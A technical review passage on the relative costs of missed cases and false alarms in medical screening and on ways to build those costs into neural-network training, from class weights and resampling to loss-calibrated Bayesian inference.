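The 24-month screening interval for low-risk patients gives a rough upper limit on how bad the NHS considers a year's delay in diagnosis. *Two-year recall for people with no diabetic retinopathy* follows 82,782 people in North East London who had two clear tests in a row. Over an average of 4.3 years, 1,788 of them developed sight-threatening disease. Testing every two years would have delayed 1,007 of those diagnoses by a year and saved up to about 175,000 screening visits, or some 175 per delayed diagnosis. A service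 that chooses to test every two years therefore treats a year's delay as no worse than about 175 extra visits. The limit would be lower if measured in hospital appointments, which cost more than screening visits. It also applies only to disease that is less than a year or so old, but a grader can also miss older disease.

A false alarm may cost very little. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* puts the cost of having an ophthalmologist read one patient's photographs at $3.21. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 economic evaluations, including two other Chinese models in which a full diagnosis costs $57 and $265. A false alarm that sends the patient to an eye clinic therefore costs perhaps 18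 to 80 times as much as one that leads to a second look at the photographs, even before travel and lost wages.

### Counting years of healthy life

Health economists compare sight with money using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1 and a year with an illness counts as less, so ten years with an illness weighted at 0.8 count as 8 QALYs. A health service sets a limit on how much it will pay for one more QALY, and economists use that limit to convert lost health into money.

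Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, used this method to choose an operating point. They simulated 30 years of annual screening by a single AI grader at 1,100 operating points for 251,535 people from a Chinese eye-screening programme, 7.44% of whom had referable retinopathy. In the simulation, patients move between disease stages with fixed probabilities, and each stage has a cost and a quality-of-life weight.

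The table shows five of the operating points. Extra costs and QALYs are relative to the most accurate point, in the second row. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, compare each row with the one above it.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra cost, million US$ | Extra QALYs | Cost of each further QALY, US$ | False alarms per further case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2% | 90.3% | −5.5 | −1,490 | – | – |
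| 93.3% | 87.7% | 0 | 0 | 3,700 | 6 |
| 94.4% | 86.3% | 2.9 | 315 | 9,100 | 16 |
| 95.8% | 82.4% | 10.7 | 699 | 20,400 | 35 |
| 96.3% | 80.4% | 14.8 | 839 | 29,400 | 50 |

Wang and colleagues set the limit at three times China's GDP per head, or $30,828 per QALY. The bottom row just meets it, so they recommend that point over the most accurate one. The last two columns show that roughly every extra $590 the service will pay for a QALY makes one more false alarm per case acceptable. The cost ratio is therefore about 52 at their limit, but only about 17 if the service pays no more than one year's GDP per head. For the invented network of the earlier sections, the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.05 cost the same at a ratio of 17.5, so the choice between them would depend on how much the country will pay for health.

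These ratios are rough because they use the number of cases in the first round of screening, and later rounds have a different mix of old and new disease. When Wang and colleagues varied the starting prevalence, moving from the most accurate point to the best-value point added an average of 51 false alarms for each extra case found at 4% prevalence, 28 at 8% and 18 at 12%. The best-value sensitivity changed little, from 95.8% to 96.6%.

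Precision is not very important here. If each QALY is worth $30,828, the point in the bottom row of the table gains $11.0 million over the most accurate point, after costs, and the point in the row above gains $10.8 million, in a programme that costs about $1.56 billion. In 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the recommended point was best in only 55%.

Counting only money would give a lower ratio. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that one more case of blindness in poor rural areas of China costs as much as 13.6 additional referrals. Only some missed patients go blind, so by that estimate a missed case would cost less than 14 false alarms. Any higher ratio reflects the value of sight itself, which the model includes through its quality weights. These weights are a weak point of the whole literature, since none of the 18 evaluations that Leigh and colleagues reviewed used a standardised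 method to measure them.

The models also differ in the share of patients they assume will attend the eye clinic after a positive result. Leigh and colleagues list assumptions from 19%, for rural patients in one Chinese model, to 100% in two others. Low attendance makes both errors less serious, because fewer of the missed patients would have gone on to treatment and fewer healthy people make a needless trip. Wang and colleagues simulate a test every year, yet they report that fewer than 20% of people with diabetes in China take up screening at all. A patient whom the software misses may not be screened again for a long time, which would make the miss more serious than the model assumes.

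### Trades that patients and clinicians accept

Surveys usually produce much higher ratios. *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) analysed 479 replies to a questionnaire posted to a random sample of American women. Asked how many false positives would be acceptable for each life that mammography saves, 63% answered 500 or more and 37% answered 10,000 or more. The researchers put the actual number between 30 and 200. Women who had had a biopsy because of a false positive were just as tolerant, with 39% accepting 10,000 or more. The question was about lives saved, however, and screening finds several cancers for each death it prevents, so the same attitudes imply a lower ratio per missed cancer.

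Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, used a discrete choice experiment, in which researchers infer how people trade one feature against another from their repeated choices between two options. The 72 patients and 50 professionals in the analysis chose between two versions of a bowel scan. The enhanced version detected 95% of cancers instead of 85%, or one more cancer detected per 5,000 people, but its specificity varied between questions, falling from 95% to 10%. Each false positive meant an unnecessary colonoscopy.

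The median participant accepted 2,250 false positives for one more cancer found. Participants knew that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, so this implies accepting four or five perforations for each additional cancer. The median was 1,250 for professionals and 4,250 for patients, the highest number the survey offered. A quarter of participants, nearly all of them patients, would not give up the better sensitivity at any number of false positives in the survey. Misunderstanding may explain some of these refusals. About a third of those who first refused to trade changed their minds when the interview program explained the harms again.

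For polyps, growths that may turn into cancer, the median was only 6 false positives per additional case. But participants gave up 45 percentage points of specificity for the better cancer test and 15 for the better polyp test, only a threefold difference. The rest of the difference in false positives arises because polyps were 125 times as common in the scenario. Boone and colleagues showed participants both percentages and numbers of people. If many of them went by the percentages, the figure of 2,250 reflects how rare the cancer is more than what they would give up to find it.

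Estimates also depend on the range of answers people are offered. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European experiment in which over 60% of 1,018 women accepted a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is fewer than seven false alarms per cancer, but the women might well have accepted more if given the option.

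Recent work on AI also suggests that women consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, but it doesn't give a ratio. Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, offered 2,063 Australian women a choice of screening services that differed in sensitivity, specificity and five other features. The women strongly preferred services with fewer missed cases, and also preferred those with fewer false positives. The University of Aberdeen's *User Preferences for the Use of AI* reports early results from the UK, where better detection and shorter waits mattered most to women and false positives had little influence.

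People care about more than error rates. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians and found that 40% put accuracy above everything else, while 42% were strongly against AI. They estimate that an unpopular form of AI could reduce participation by up to 22%, which would outweigh any plausible gain in sensitivity. If a test finds 95% of cases instead of 90% but 22% of participants stay away, the programme finds about 74% of the cases among its original participants, down from 90%.

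Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies of this kind. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings. In the one study of eye-disease screening, with 39 medical staff and 318 residents in China, the most important feature was instead interaction, a category that includes how AI and clinicians share the work. All 27 studies used hypothetical choices, and none checked them against what people later did.

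Whether to use patients' or professionals' answers is also an open question. Professionals have seen what an unnecessary colonoscopy involves, but patients bear the consequences of both errors. In Boone and colleagues' data, the ratio for cancer changes by a factor of more than three depending on which group's answers are used.

### Reward tables from dermatologists

Specialists can also state the costs directly. For *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists agreed on a table of rewards and penalties for every combination of true condition and diagnosis. The researchers started with a network that could sort photographs into seven kinds of skin lesion. They then trained a second model on top of it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries answers and learns which ones earn the most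 reward.

On 1,511 test photographs, sensitivity for melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, rose from 61.4% to 79.5%. For basal cell carcinoma, a more common cancer, it rose from about 79% to 87%. Average accuracy also rose, from 77.8% to 79.2%, but the number of wrong diagnoses increased from 298 to 333. Both can happen if the average gives each of the seven diagnoses equal weight, so that 35 vascular lesions count as much as 908 moles. The model correctly identified about 38 more cases of the two cancers, so it must have made about 73 more mistakes on the other lesions, or roughly two for each additional cancer identified.

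The downside is easier to see in a harder test, with 7,375 lesions from 524 high-risk patients. Only 55 of the lesions were melanomas, all at an early stage. A network that counted all errors equally would have recommended removing 5 of them. With rewards set by experienced dermatologists, the model would have recommended removing 34 and monitoring another 11. It would also have recommended monitoring 3,045 benign lesions, about 68 for each melanoma it flagged for removal or monitoring. The number of patients who had more than three benign lesions removed would have risen from 2 to 23.

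Much of the benefit seems to come from stating the costs at all. When the only options were to remove a lesion or leave it, the reward-trained model removed 88.0% of malignant lesions, and the original network with expert thresholds removed 88.9%. When local treatment was added as a third option, the reward-trained model mismanaged 13.4% of malignant lesions, and the network with thresholds mismanaged 5.2%. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that all the rewards came from physicians. Judging by the bowel-screening survey, patients might have set heavier penalties for missed cancers.

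### The case for a lower ratio

A high ratio assumes that finding disease helps the patient, which is not always true. Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease that would never have caused harm. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* models 1,000 women who have mammograms every two years from age 40 to 74. Adding AI avoids 2.1 missed screens, 49 false positives and 0.13 deaths, but it is not cost-effective. According to the study's published summary, this is because the AI finds small precancerous lesions, many of them harmless but all costly to treat.

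Sensitivity and specificity don't measure overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed patient counts as a true positive. In Elkan's version of the formula, overdiagnosis raises the cost of a true positive, which reduces the extra cost of a miss. People seem to care about overdiagnosis once they hear of it. Schwartz and colleagues found that only 6% of the women they surveyed knew of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast lesion that often never becomes invasive. After a short explanation, 60% wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening, while 38% wanted to take false positives into account.

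False alarms also cause distress. For *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (1990), Gram, Lund and Slenker interviewed 126 Norwegian women 18 months after screening and found that 29% were anxious about breast cancer, against 13% of women with a normal result. For 5%, the false alarm was the worst thing they had ever experienced, though 98% of the women would attend again. Later findings differ on how long the distress lasts. Two European studies in the review of women's values found effects after three years, while an American one found none after a year. A false alarm in eye screening probably causes less fear than a suspicion of cancer, and eye screening has no equivalent of a breast biopsy.

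The harm from a false alarm also depends on how many other false alarms there are. Lowering the invented network's threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the number of positive results per 1,000 people from 285 to 470. If the clinic can see only 300 of these people promptly, the other 170 have to wait. Some of them have the disease, so false alarms delay treatment for people the test correctly identified. MIMS's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?* quotes researchers who call the false-positive burden of a fully automated screening strategy in Singapore "a key practical and ethical barrier".

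Graders who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. In Wang and colleagues' model at 4% prevalence, the best-value operating point has a positive predictive value of 18.5%, so more than four in five alerts are wrong. Suppose the invented network runs at 96% sensitivity and a tired grader overrules one in ten of its correct alerts. The combined sensitivity is then 86%. At the higher threshold, the network alone reaches 88% with half as many false alarms.

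Despite these objections, a missed case is still worse than a false alarm. The lowest ratio in these studies is 6, and the objections concern how far above 1 the ratio should be. They matter most when a positive result sends the patient straight to invasive treatment or to a crowded clinic.

### Several ratios for one disease

The table collects the main estimates, with what each counts as an error.

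| Source | The missed case | The false alarm | False alarms accepted per missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues, professionals | Bowel polyp | Colonoscopy | 6 |
| Boone and colleagues, patients | Bowel polyp | Colonoscopy | 22 |
| Wang and colleagues, limit of one year's GDP per head | Referable retinopathy | Eye referral | About 17 |
| Wang and colleagues, limit of three years' GDP per head | Referable retinopathy | Eye referral | About 52 |
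| Boone and colleagues, professionals | Bowel cancer | Colonoscopy | 1,250 |
| Boone and colleagues, patients | Bowel cancer | Colonoscopy | 4,250 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Death from breast cancer | False-positive mammogram | 500 or more, for 63% of women |

The only estimates for the eye come from a single model of one country, and even in that model "referable retinopathy" covers conditions that differ as much as a polyp and a cancer. Suppose that missing a patient with proliferative disease does 100 units of harm and missing any other referable patient does 10. Of the 24,479 referable cases in the London data, 1,978 were proliferative, so the average miss does about 17 units of harm. Two systems that each miss 10% of these cases have the same sensitivity, and a single ratio of 17 would rate them as equal. But if one misses all grades at the same rate and the other misses only non-proliferative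 cases, the first does about 42,300 units of harm through its misses and the second about 24,500.

How much worse a missed case is also depends on the patient. Wang and colleagues found that younger groups need higher sensitivity, presumably because a young person has more years to live with lost sight. *Cost-effectiveness of biennial screening for diabetes related retinopathy* estimates how much the NHS would save in Wales for each QALY lost if people without retinopathy were screened every two years instead of every year. It treats savings above £20,000 as worthwhile. The saving is £106,075 for people with type 2 diabetes and well-controlled blood sugar, but £11,089 for people with type 1 diabetes and poor control, so the longer interval isn't worthwhile for the second group.

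Part of that gap is a difference in risk, which belongs in the probability of disease, not in the cost ratio. The same applies to the London cohort, where sight-threatening disease appeared each year in 0.34% of white, 0.55% of South Asian and 0.77% of Black people. If a service already correctly predicts a higher probability for a high-risk group, raising the ratio for that group as well would count the same risk twice. The ratio should change only when the consequences of an error change, for example because the disease progresses faster or the next test is two years away instead of one.

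The ratio of harm between a missed case and a false alarm may depend most on what happens after a positive result. If a human grader checks every positive, a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading time, and a high ratio is easy to defend. If the software refers patients directly to hospital, a false alarm uses up an appointment, and the ratio is lower. A service that uses one network for both purposes therefore needs two thresholds, a low one for requesting a second reading and a higher one for sending the patient to a clinic.

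## Building unequal costs into the training of a network

A service that knows its cost ratio can train an ordinary network and account for the costs afterwards by moving the decision threshold. Many engineers account for them earlier, some by counting missed cases more heavily in the training loss. With a Bayesian neural network, the costs can also influence which weight settings are included in the average that produces a prediction. Moving the threshold takes the least work, and in experiments with reliable training labels, the other two methods have added little benefit beyond it.

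### Class weights and the scores they produce

Training adjusts a network to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the training labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For one photograph, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is zero for a prediction that is certain and correct, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Weighted cross-entropy multiplies each photograph's loss by a class weight α, which depends on the true class:

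weighted cross-entropy = −Σ α(true class) × log *p*(true class).

Suppose α is 10 for people with the disease and 1 for everyone else. Take a large group of patients who look alike to the network, so that all of them get the same score *s*, and let *r* be the share who have the disease. The average loss in this group is −[α*r* log *s* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *s*)], and it is lowest when

*s* = α*r* / (α*r* + 1 − *r*).

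Weighting multiplies the predicted odds of disease by α. With a class weight of α = 10, patients with a real risk of 15% get a score of 64%, and patients with a real risk of 9.1% get 50%. A network trained with this weight and used with a threshold of 50% therefore makes the same decisions as an unweighted network with a threshold of 9.1%, the cost-based threshold for a ratio of 10.

An engineer can easily count the costs twice by treating the weighted network's score as a probability and applying the 9.1% threshold to it. The system then calls everyone positive whose real risk exceeds 1%, which is the right threshold for a cost ratio of 100. The engineer can avoid this by converting the score back to the real risk before applying the threshold. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) derives the correction from the loss function. With two classes, the real risk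 is *s* / (*s* + α(1 − *s*)).

Class weights also express costs coarsely, because each true class has only one weight. In the three-diagnosis table for the invented diabetes clinic, calling a severely ill patient healthy costs £100 and calling the same patient mildly ill costs £35. A single weight for severely ill patients can't represent that difference.

### Resampling and calibration

Changing the training data has much the same effect as changing the loss. Oversampling duplicates cases of the rarer class, undersampling discards cases of the more common one, and SMOTE, a popular method, creates artificial cases between real ones. Researchers mostly use these methods to make the two classes equal in size without having a cost ratio in mind, but doing so implies one. If one person in eight has the disease, balancing the data is equivalent to giving the diseased class a weight of 7, whether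 or not a missed case is seven times as bad as a false alarm.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression, a simple model that adds up risk factors, with and without resampling. The data came from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near the ovary, 20% of whom had cancer. The AUC was 79% to 80% either way. At the default threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Resampling raised sensitivity to around 70% and lowered specificity to around 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, had about the same effect.

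The original model's probabilities, however, were right on average, while the resampled models overstated the logarithm of the odds by 1.32 to 1.50, in line with the 1.44 predicted by the formula above. With a shift of 1.44, a woman with a score of 30% has a real risk of about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the harm by net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by their relative cost, per person tested. At thresholds of 30% and above, the resampled models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better than using them.

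Later studies found the same pattern in more complex models. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets, with 605,842 patients in total, to predict outcomes such as undiagnosed diabetes and death from sepsis. Balancing the classes lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. These increases in the Brier score are large. If an outcome affects 10% of patients, a model that gives everyone a probability of 10% has a Brier score of 0.09, and six of the ten outcomes affected fewer than 10% of patients.

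It is less clear whether recalibration can repair the damage. A review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration didn't always restore good probabilities. The review also searched 76 papers on resampling and found that none had used a calibration measure to evaluate a method. This may help explain why resampling has lasted. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), however, tested models built from decision trees and concluded that SMOTE usually improves ranking enough to justify a small loss of calibration, though undersampling is dangerous when the disease is rare. Andersen and colleagues found no such improvement in ranking, and their evidence is closer to clinical use.

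*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system for an outcome with a 4.4% event rate. Its designers reject oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but they weight events about 22 times as heavily as non-events. In theory, this weighting has the same effect, because a patient with the average risk of 4.4% would get a score of about 50%. Such a system needs the correction as much as one trained on resampled data.

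In deep networks, the shift is hard to predict. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weighting made a clear difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A 2025 repeat, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, had consistent results. The effect fades because a large network can eventually fit every training label almost perfectly. Each photograph's loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by ten changes little. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this mathematically. Penalising large network weights restores part of the effect, but dropout does not.

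A class weight of 10 may therefore multiply the network's predicted odds by ten or by three, or barely change them, depending on how long training lasts and how strongly the engineer regularizes the network. Dividing the predicted odds by ten afterwards could overcorrect. The engineer has to measure calibration on separate labelled photographs, and so might as well have trained without weights.

### Loss-calibrated inference

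In theory, a Bayesian neural network does not need the costs during training. If it averages over the exact posterior, choosing the label with the highest expected utility makes the best possible use of the data. But in practice it has only an approximation of the posterior, which may be good overall and poor in the region that matters for the decision.

Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, illustrate this with a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical point. An operator who uses standard variational inference to approximate it with a single bell curve gets a curve around the large peak, concludes that the plant is safe and keeps it running. A curve that fits the posterior less well overall but puts the right amount of probability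 above the critical temperature would lead to the correct decision to shut down. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose taking the costs of errors into account when choosing the approximation, and call this loss calibration. Despite the name, the method doesn't aim to make predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

Cobb and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. For one patient *x*, one proposed label *h* and one setting *w* of the network's weights, the expected utility is

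G(*h* | *x*, *w*) = Σ_c u(*h*, c) × p(c | *x*, *w*),

where c runs over the possible true conditions. For a whole training set with proposed labels H = (*h*₁, *h*₂, …), they multiply these values over all patients and average over the posterior:

G(H) = ∫ [G(*h*₁ | *x*₁, *w*) × G(*h*₂ | *x*₂, *w*) × …] × p(*w* | data) d*w*.

Decision theory normally adds utilities across patients. Multiplying them instead is a modelling choice. The logarithm of the product is then a sum, but one patient with an expected utility near zero can outweigh many good outcomes.

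The integral is intractable, so the next step replaces it with something smaller that a computer can maximise. Let *q*(*w*) be the approximate posterior, and write G(H | *w*) for the product in square brackets. Multiplying and dividing by *q*, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), gives

log G(H) ≥ ∫ *q*(*w*) × log [p(*w* | data) × G(H | *w*) / *q*(*w*)] d*w*

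= −KL(*q*, posterior) + ∫ *q*(*w*) × log G(H | *w*) d*w*.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Standard variational inference only minimises this divergence. The new second term favours weight settings under which the proposed labels have high expected utility. Maximising the two terms together is equivalent to fitting *q* to a modified posterior, in which each setting's probability is multiplied by G(H | *w*).

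With dropout as the approximation, the loss to minimise becomes

−Σ log p(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ) + ‖*w*‖² − Σ log Σ_c u(*h*ᵢ, c) × p(c | *x*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the training label and *w*ᵢ the set of weights left after dropout has switched off some units. The first two terms are the ordinary dropout loss, cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. The last is the utility penalty.

The labels *h* and the network depend on each other, so training alternates between updating them. For each photograph in a small batch, the program makes several dropout passes, averages each label's expected utility over those passes and picks the label with the highest average. It then holds those labels fixed, draws a new dropout pattern and moves the weights one step in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats both steps with new batches until the weights settle.

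The patient from the invented clinic had probabilities of 0.55 for healthy, 0.25 for mild and 0.20 for severe disease. The chosen label was "mild", with an expected utility of 1.42. Shifting 0.10 of probability from healthy to mild raises the expected utility to 1.50 and lowers the penalty by 0.055. If the training label is "healthy", the same shift raises the cross-entropy by 0.20, which outweighs the drop in the penalty. The penalty has more influence where the data are ambiguous.

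The penalty depends on the label the decision rule chooses, not on the training label, so it rewards confidence in the current choice. When the rule calls a patient healthy, moving probability from severe to healthy raises the expected utility by 2.0 per unit of probability. When it calls a patient severely ill, the opposite move raises it by only 0.9. The penalty therefore pushes hardest towards ruling out severe illness in patients called healthy, where a mistake is most serious. If such a patient is ill, only the cross-entropy term corrects this. The method does not simply make a network more cautious, as a class weight does.

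### Blood sugar, digits and street scenes

Cobb and colleagues tested three kinds of network: a standard one trained with ordinary dropout, one trained with weighted cross-entropy and one trained with the loss-calibrated method. They applied the table of utilities to the outputs of all three. None of their experiments used retinal images.

The first experiment used the diabetes clinic's simulated blood-sugar tests. Among the 150 training labels, 30% of those for healthy patients and 42% of those for each ill group were deliberately wrong. The last column below applies the clinic's costs to 100 patients of each kind.

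| Network | Healthy, called healthy | Healthy, called mild | Healthy, called severe | Severe, called mild | Total cost for 300 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 18% | 6% | 0% | £1,050 |
| Weighted | 15% | 67% | 18% | 2% | £3,620 |
| Loss-calibrated | 90% | 8% | 2% | 3% | £545 |

No network classified a mildly or severely ill patient as healthy. The loss-calibrated network had the lowest cost because it raised fewer false alarms, but it classified 3% of the severely ill patients as mildly ill. That fits with how its penalty tends to reinforce the chosen label.

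The weighted network did badly largely because Cobb and colleagues counted the costs twice. They chose class weights of 1, 2 and 2 by trial, to match the utilities, and then applied the utilities again when choosing labels. A short calculation reproduces the failure. Training labels for truly healthy patients were 70% "healthy", 16% "mild" and 14% "severe", so a network that had learned these frequencies would predict them for a typical healthy patient. The expected utilities are then 1.56 for "healthy" and 1.34 for "mild", and the patient gets the right label. Doubling the weight of the two ill classes changes the predictions to 54%, 25% and 22%. The expected utilities become 1.32 for "healthy" and 1.42 for "mild", so the same patient is labelled mildly ill. Dividing out the class weights before applying the utilities would have prevented this.

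The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 2,500 training images and 10,000 test images. A correct answer earned a utility of 1, a wrong guess of 3 or 8 earned 0.3, and any other wrong guess earned 0. This encouraged the networks to guess 3 or 8 when in doubt. With clean training labels, all three networks achieved similar utility. When Cobb and colleagues replaced half of the labels with random ones, the loss-calibrated network did best and the weighted one did worse than the standard one, probably because it fitted the wrong labels too closely. The differences were smaller when 25% or 10% of the labels were random.

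Labels in eye screening also contain errors, but replacing labels at random is a poor model of those errors. Graders are much more likely to confuse neighbouring grades than to call active proliferative disease healthy, and certainly fewer than half of all grades are random. The benefit seen on digits with noisy labels may therefore not carry over to eye screening.

The third experiment used CamVid, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, and the network had to label every pixel. Cobb and colleagues trained on 367 images and tested on 233, with utilities that favoured guessing cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They scored each network twice, once using the most probable label for each pixel and once using the label with the highest expected utility.

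| Network | Utility, most probable label | Utility, best label by expected utility | Accuracy, best label by expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.619 | 0.676 | 78.1% |
| Weighted | 0.633 | 0.682 | 79.6% |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 | 81.8% |

Using the costs only to choose labels raised the standard network's utility by 0.057. Loss-calibrated training added another 0.009. So about 86% of the total improvement came from the equivalent of moving a threshold, with no change to training. Loss-calibrated training did help with rare, important objects such as pedestrians. The overlap between predicted and true pedestrian areas, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.06 to 0.13, which is still poor.

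If the underlying problem is a bad approximation, another remedy is to find a better one. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues had already compared the two approaches on 100 small synthetic datasets, measuring excess cost on a scale from 0 for the best possible decisions to 1 for the worst. A more accurate method called expectation propagation, which ignored the costs, did much better than a crude approximation, even when the crude one was loss-calibrated. At a cost ratio of about 19, the crude approximation scored 0.1891, its loss-calibrated version 0.1890 and expectation propagation 0.0033. At a ratio of about 5, the scores were 0.0099, 0.0084 and 0.0011. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) later combined the two ideas.

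### The effect of adding a constant

Adding the same number to every utility never changes which label is best. It should not change the trained network either, but in loss-calibrated inference it does, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the expected utility. For the patient above, shifting 0.10 of probability from healthy to mild raised the expected utility from 1.42 to 1.50 and lowered the penalty by 0.055. If every entry in the table were 10 higher, the same shift would raise the expected utility from 11.42 to 11.50 and lower the penalty by only 0.007, about an eighth as much.

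Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, analyse this in general. If the lowest utility is 0 and one multiplies all utilities by *a* and adds *b*, the penalty depends on

log(*b* + *a*G) = log *b* + log(1 + (*a*/*b*) × G).

The first term is a constant and has no effect on training. The second shrinks to zero as *b* grows, so the method approaches standard variational inference. The second term has the strongest effect when *b* is 0, meaning the worst outcome has a utility of zero. In that case the multiplier *a* no longer matters. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues noticed the same limit in 2011.

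Two hospitals with identical costs but different baselines would therefore get different networks. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues treat the baseline as a setting to adjust. They recommend a minimum utility of zero, as in the clinic's table. For problems where costs have no upper limit, they set the zero point at a high percentile of the costs that a standard model incurs, and found that any percentile from the 50th to the 95th worked well. That is sensible engineering, but it means that the utilities express what the clinic cares about and also determine how far training may depart from the best fit to the data. An engineer cannot use a cost study to determine how far that should be. The method also achieved only modest gains, reducing costs by 1% in a model of eight schools and by 1% to 4% in a model of music listening, and was about ten times slower than standard training.

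In *On Calibrated Model Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Ghoshal and Tucker (2022) trained networks to sort 5,941 chest X-rays into normal, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and Covid-19. A standard Bayesian network had an accuracy of 70% and an expected loss of 0.20. With weighted cross-entropy, accuracy was 74% and expected loss was 0.16. With loss calibration, accuracy was 81% and expected loss was 0.12. The weighted network had the lowest expected calibration error, at 4.7%, compared with 7.0% for the loss-calibrated network and 13.3% for the standard one.

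Yet Ghoshal and Tucker's utilities run from 1.2 to 2.1, well above zero, which weakens the penalty. More importantly, they set out to make missed infections count for more, but they gave the same utility, 1.2, to calling a Covid-19 patient normal and calling a normal patient infected. The cost ratio between those two errors is therefore 1. Only 68 of the images showed Covid-19, and a fifth of the data was held back for testing, so about 14 were available to measure how many infections the network missed. The study shows that the method can train a more accurate network on X-rays, but it is a weak test of unequal costs.

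### Corrections after training

Loss-calibrated inference requires new training each time the cost ratio changes, as it may when a clinic becomes crowded or a service begins to use software for a different step. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*. Their more basic objection is that beliefs about the network's weights should depend on the data, so a change in preferences is no reason to change them.

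Their alternative leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a second one to its predictions. This requires additional photographs but no labels for them. Like Cobb and colleagues' method, it alternates between choosing the decisions with the lowest expected cost and adjusting the second network to keep that cost low while staying close to the original probabilities. The second network needs only one pass for each new photograph, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs many.

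On synthetic data where a missed case cost ten times as much as a false alarm, the correction lowered the average cost from 0.019 to 0.016 for variational inference, and by 0.001 and 0.003 for two other approximations. These gains are uncertain because the results varied by about 0.01 between repetitions. On photographs of everyday objects with wrong training labels, the correction helped most at moderate noise levels and little at low or very high ones. It also improved detection of pedestrians and cars in the street scenes.

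These gains from Vadera and colleagues' method may come partly from cleaning up a noisy network, which simpler methods could also do. Suppose the second network began with the original decisions and could fit every patient exactly. If a missed case costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.1, the threshold for calling a patient positive is 9.1%. The correction lowers a predicted risk of 5% to about 2% and raises a risk of 20% to about 22%, so neither patient's decision changes. Any improvement must therefore come from the second network's inability to fit every patient exactly, which smooths out erratic predictions among similar cases.

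A more direct fix is to correct the probabilities near the decision threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* describes a version of ordinary recalibration that does this by giving most weight to patients near the threshold, such as those with predicted risks between 25% and 35% when the threshold is 30%. The method needs patients with known diagnoses, but a screening service with human graders has plenty of them.

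Recent work on retinal images has focused more on uncertainty than on costs. *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) trains Bayesian neural networks for retinopathy, pneumonia and skin lesions with an added penalty for predictions that are certain but wrong, or uncertain but right. The paper reports better calibration on all three tasks, even with little data. But the penalty is the same for a confident missed case as for a confident false alarm, so a service would still have to apply its cost ratio afterwards.

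### Stating the costs in a prompt

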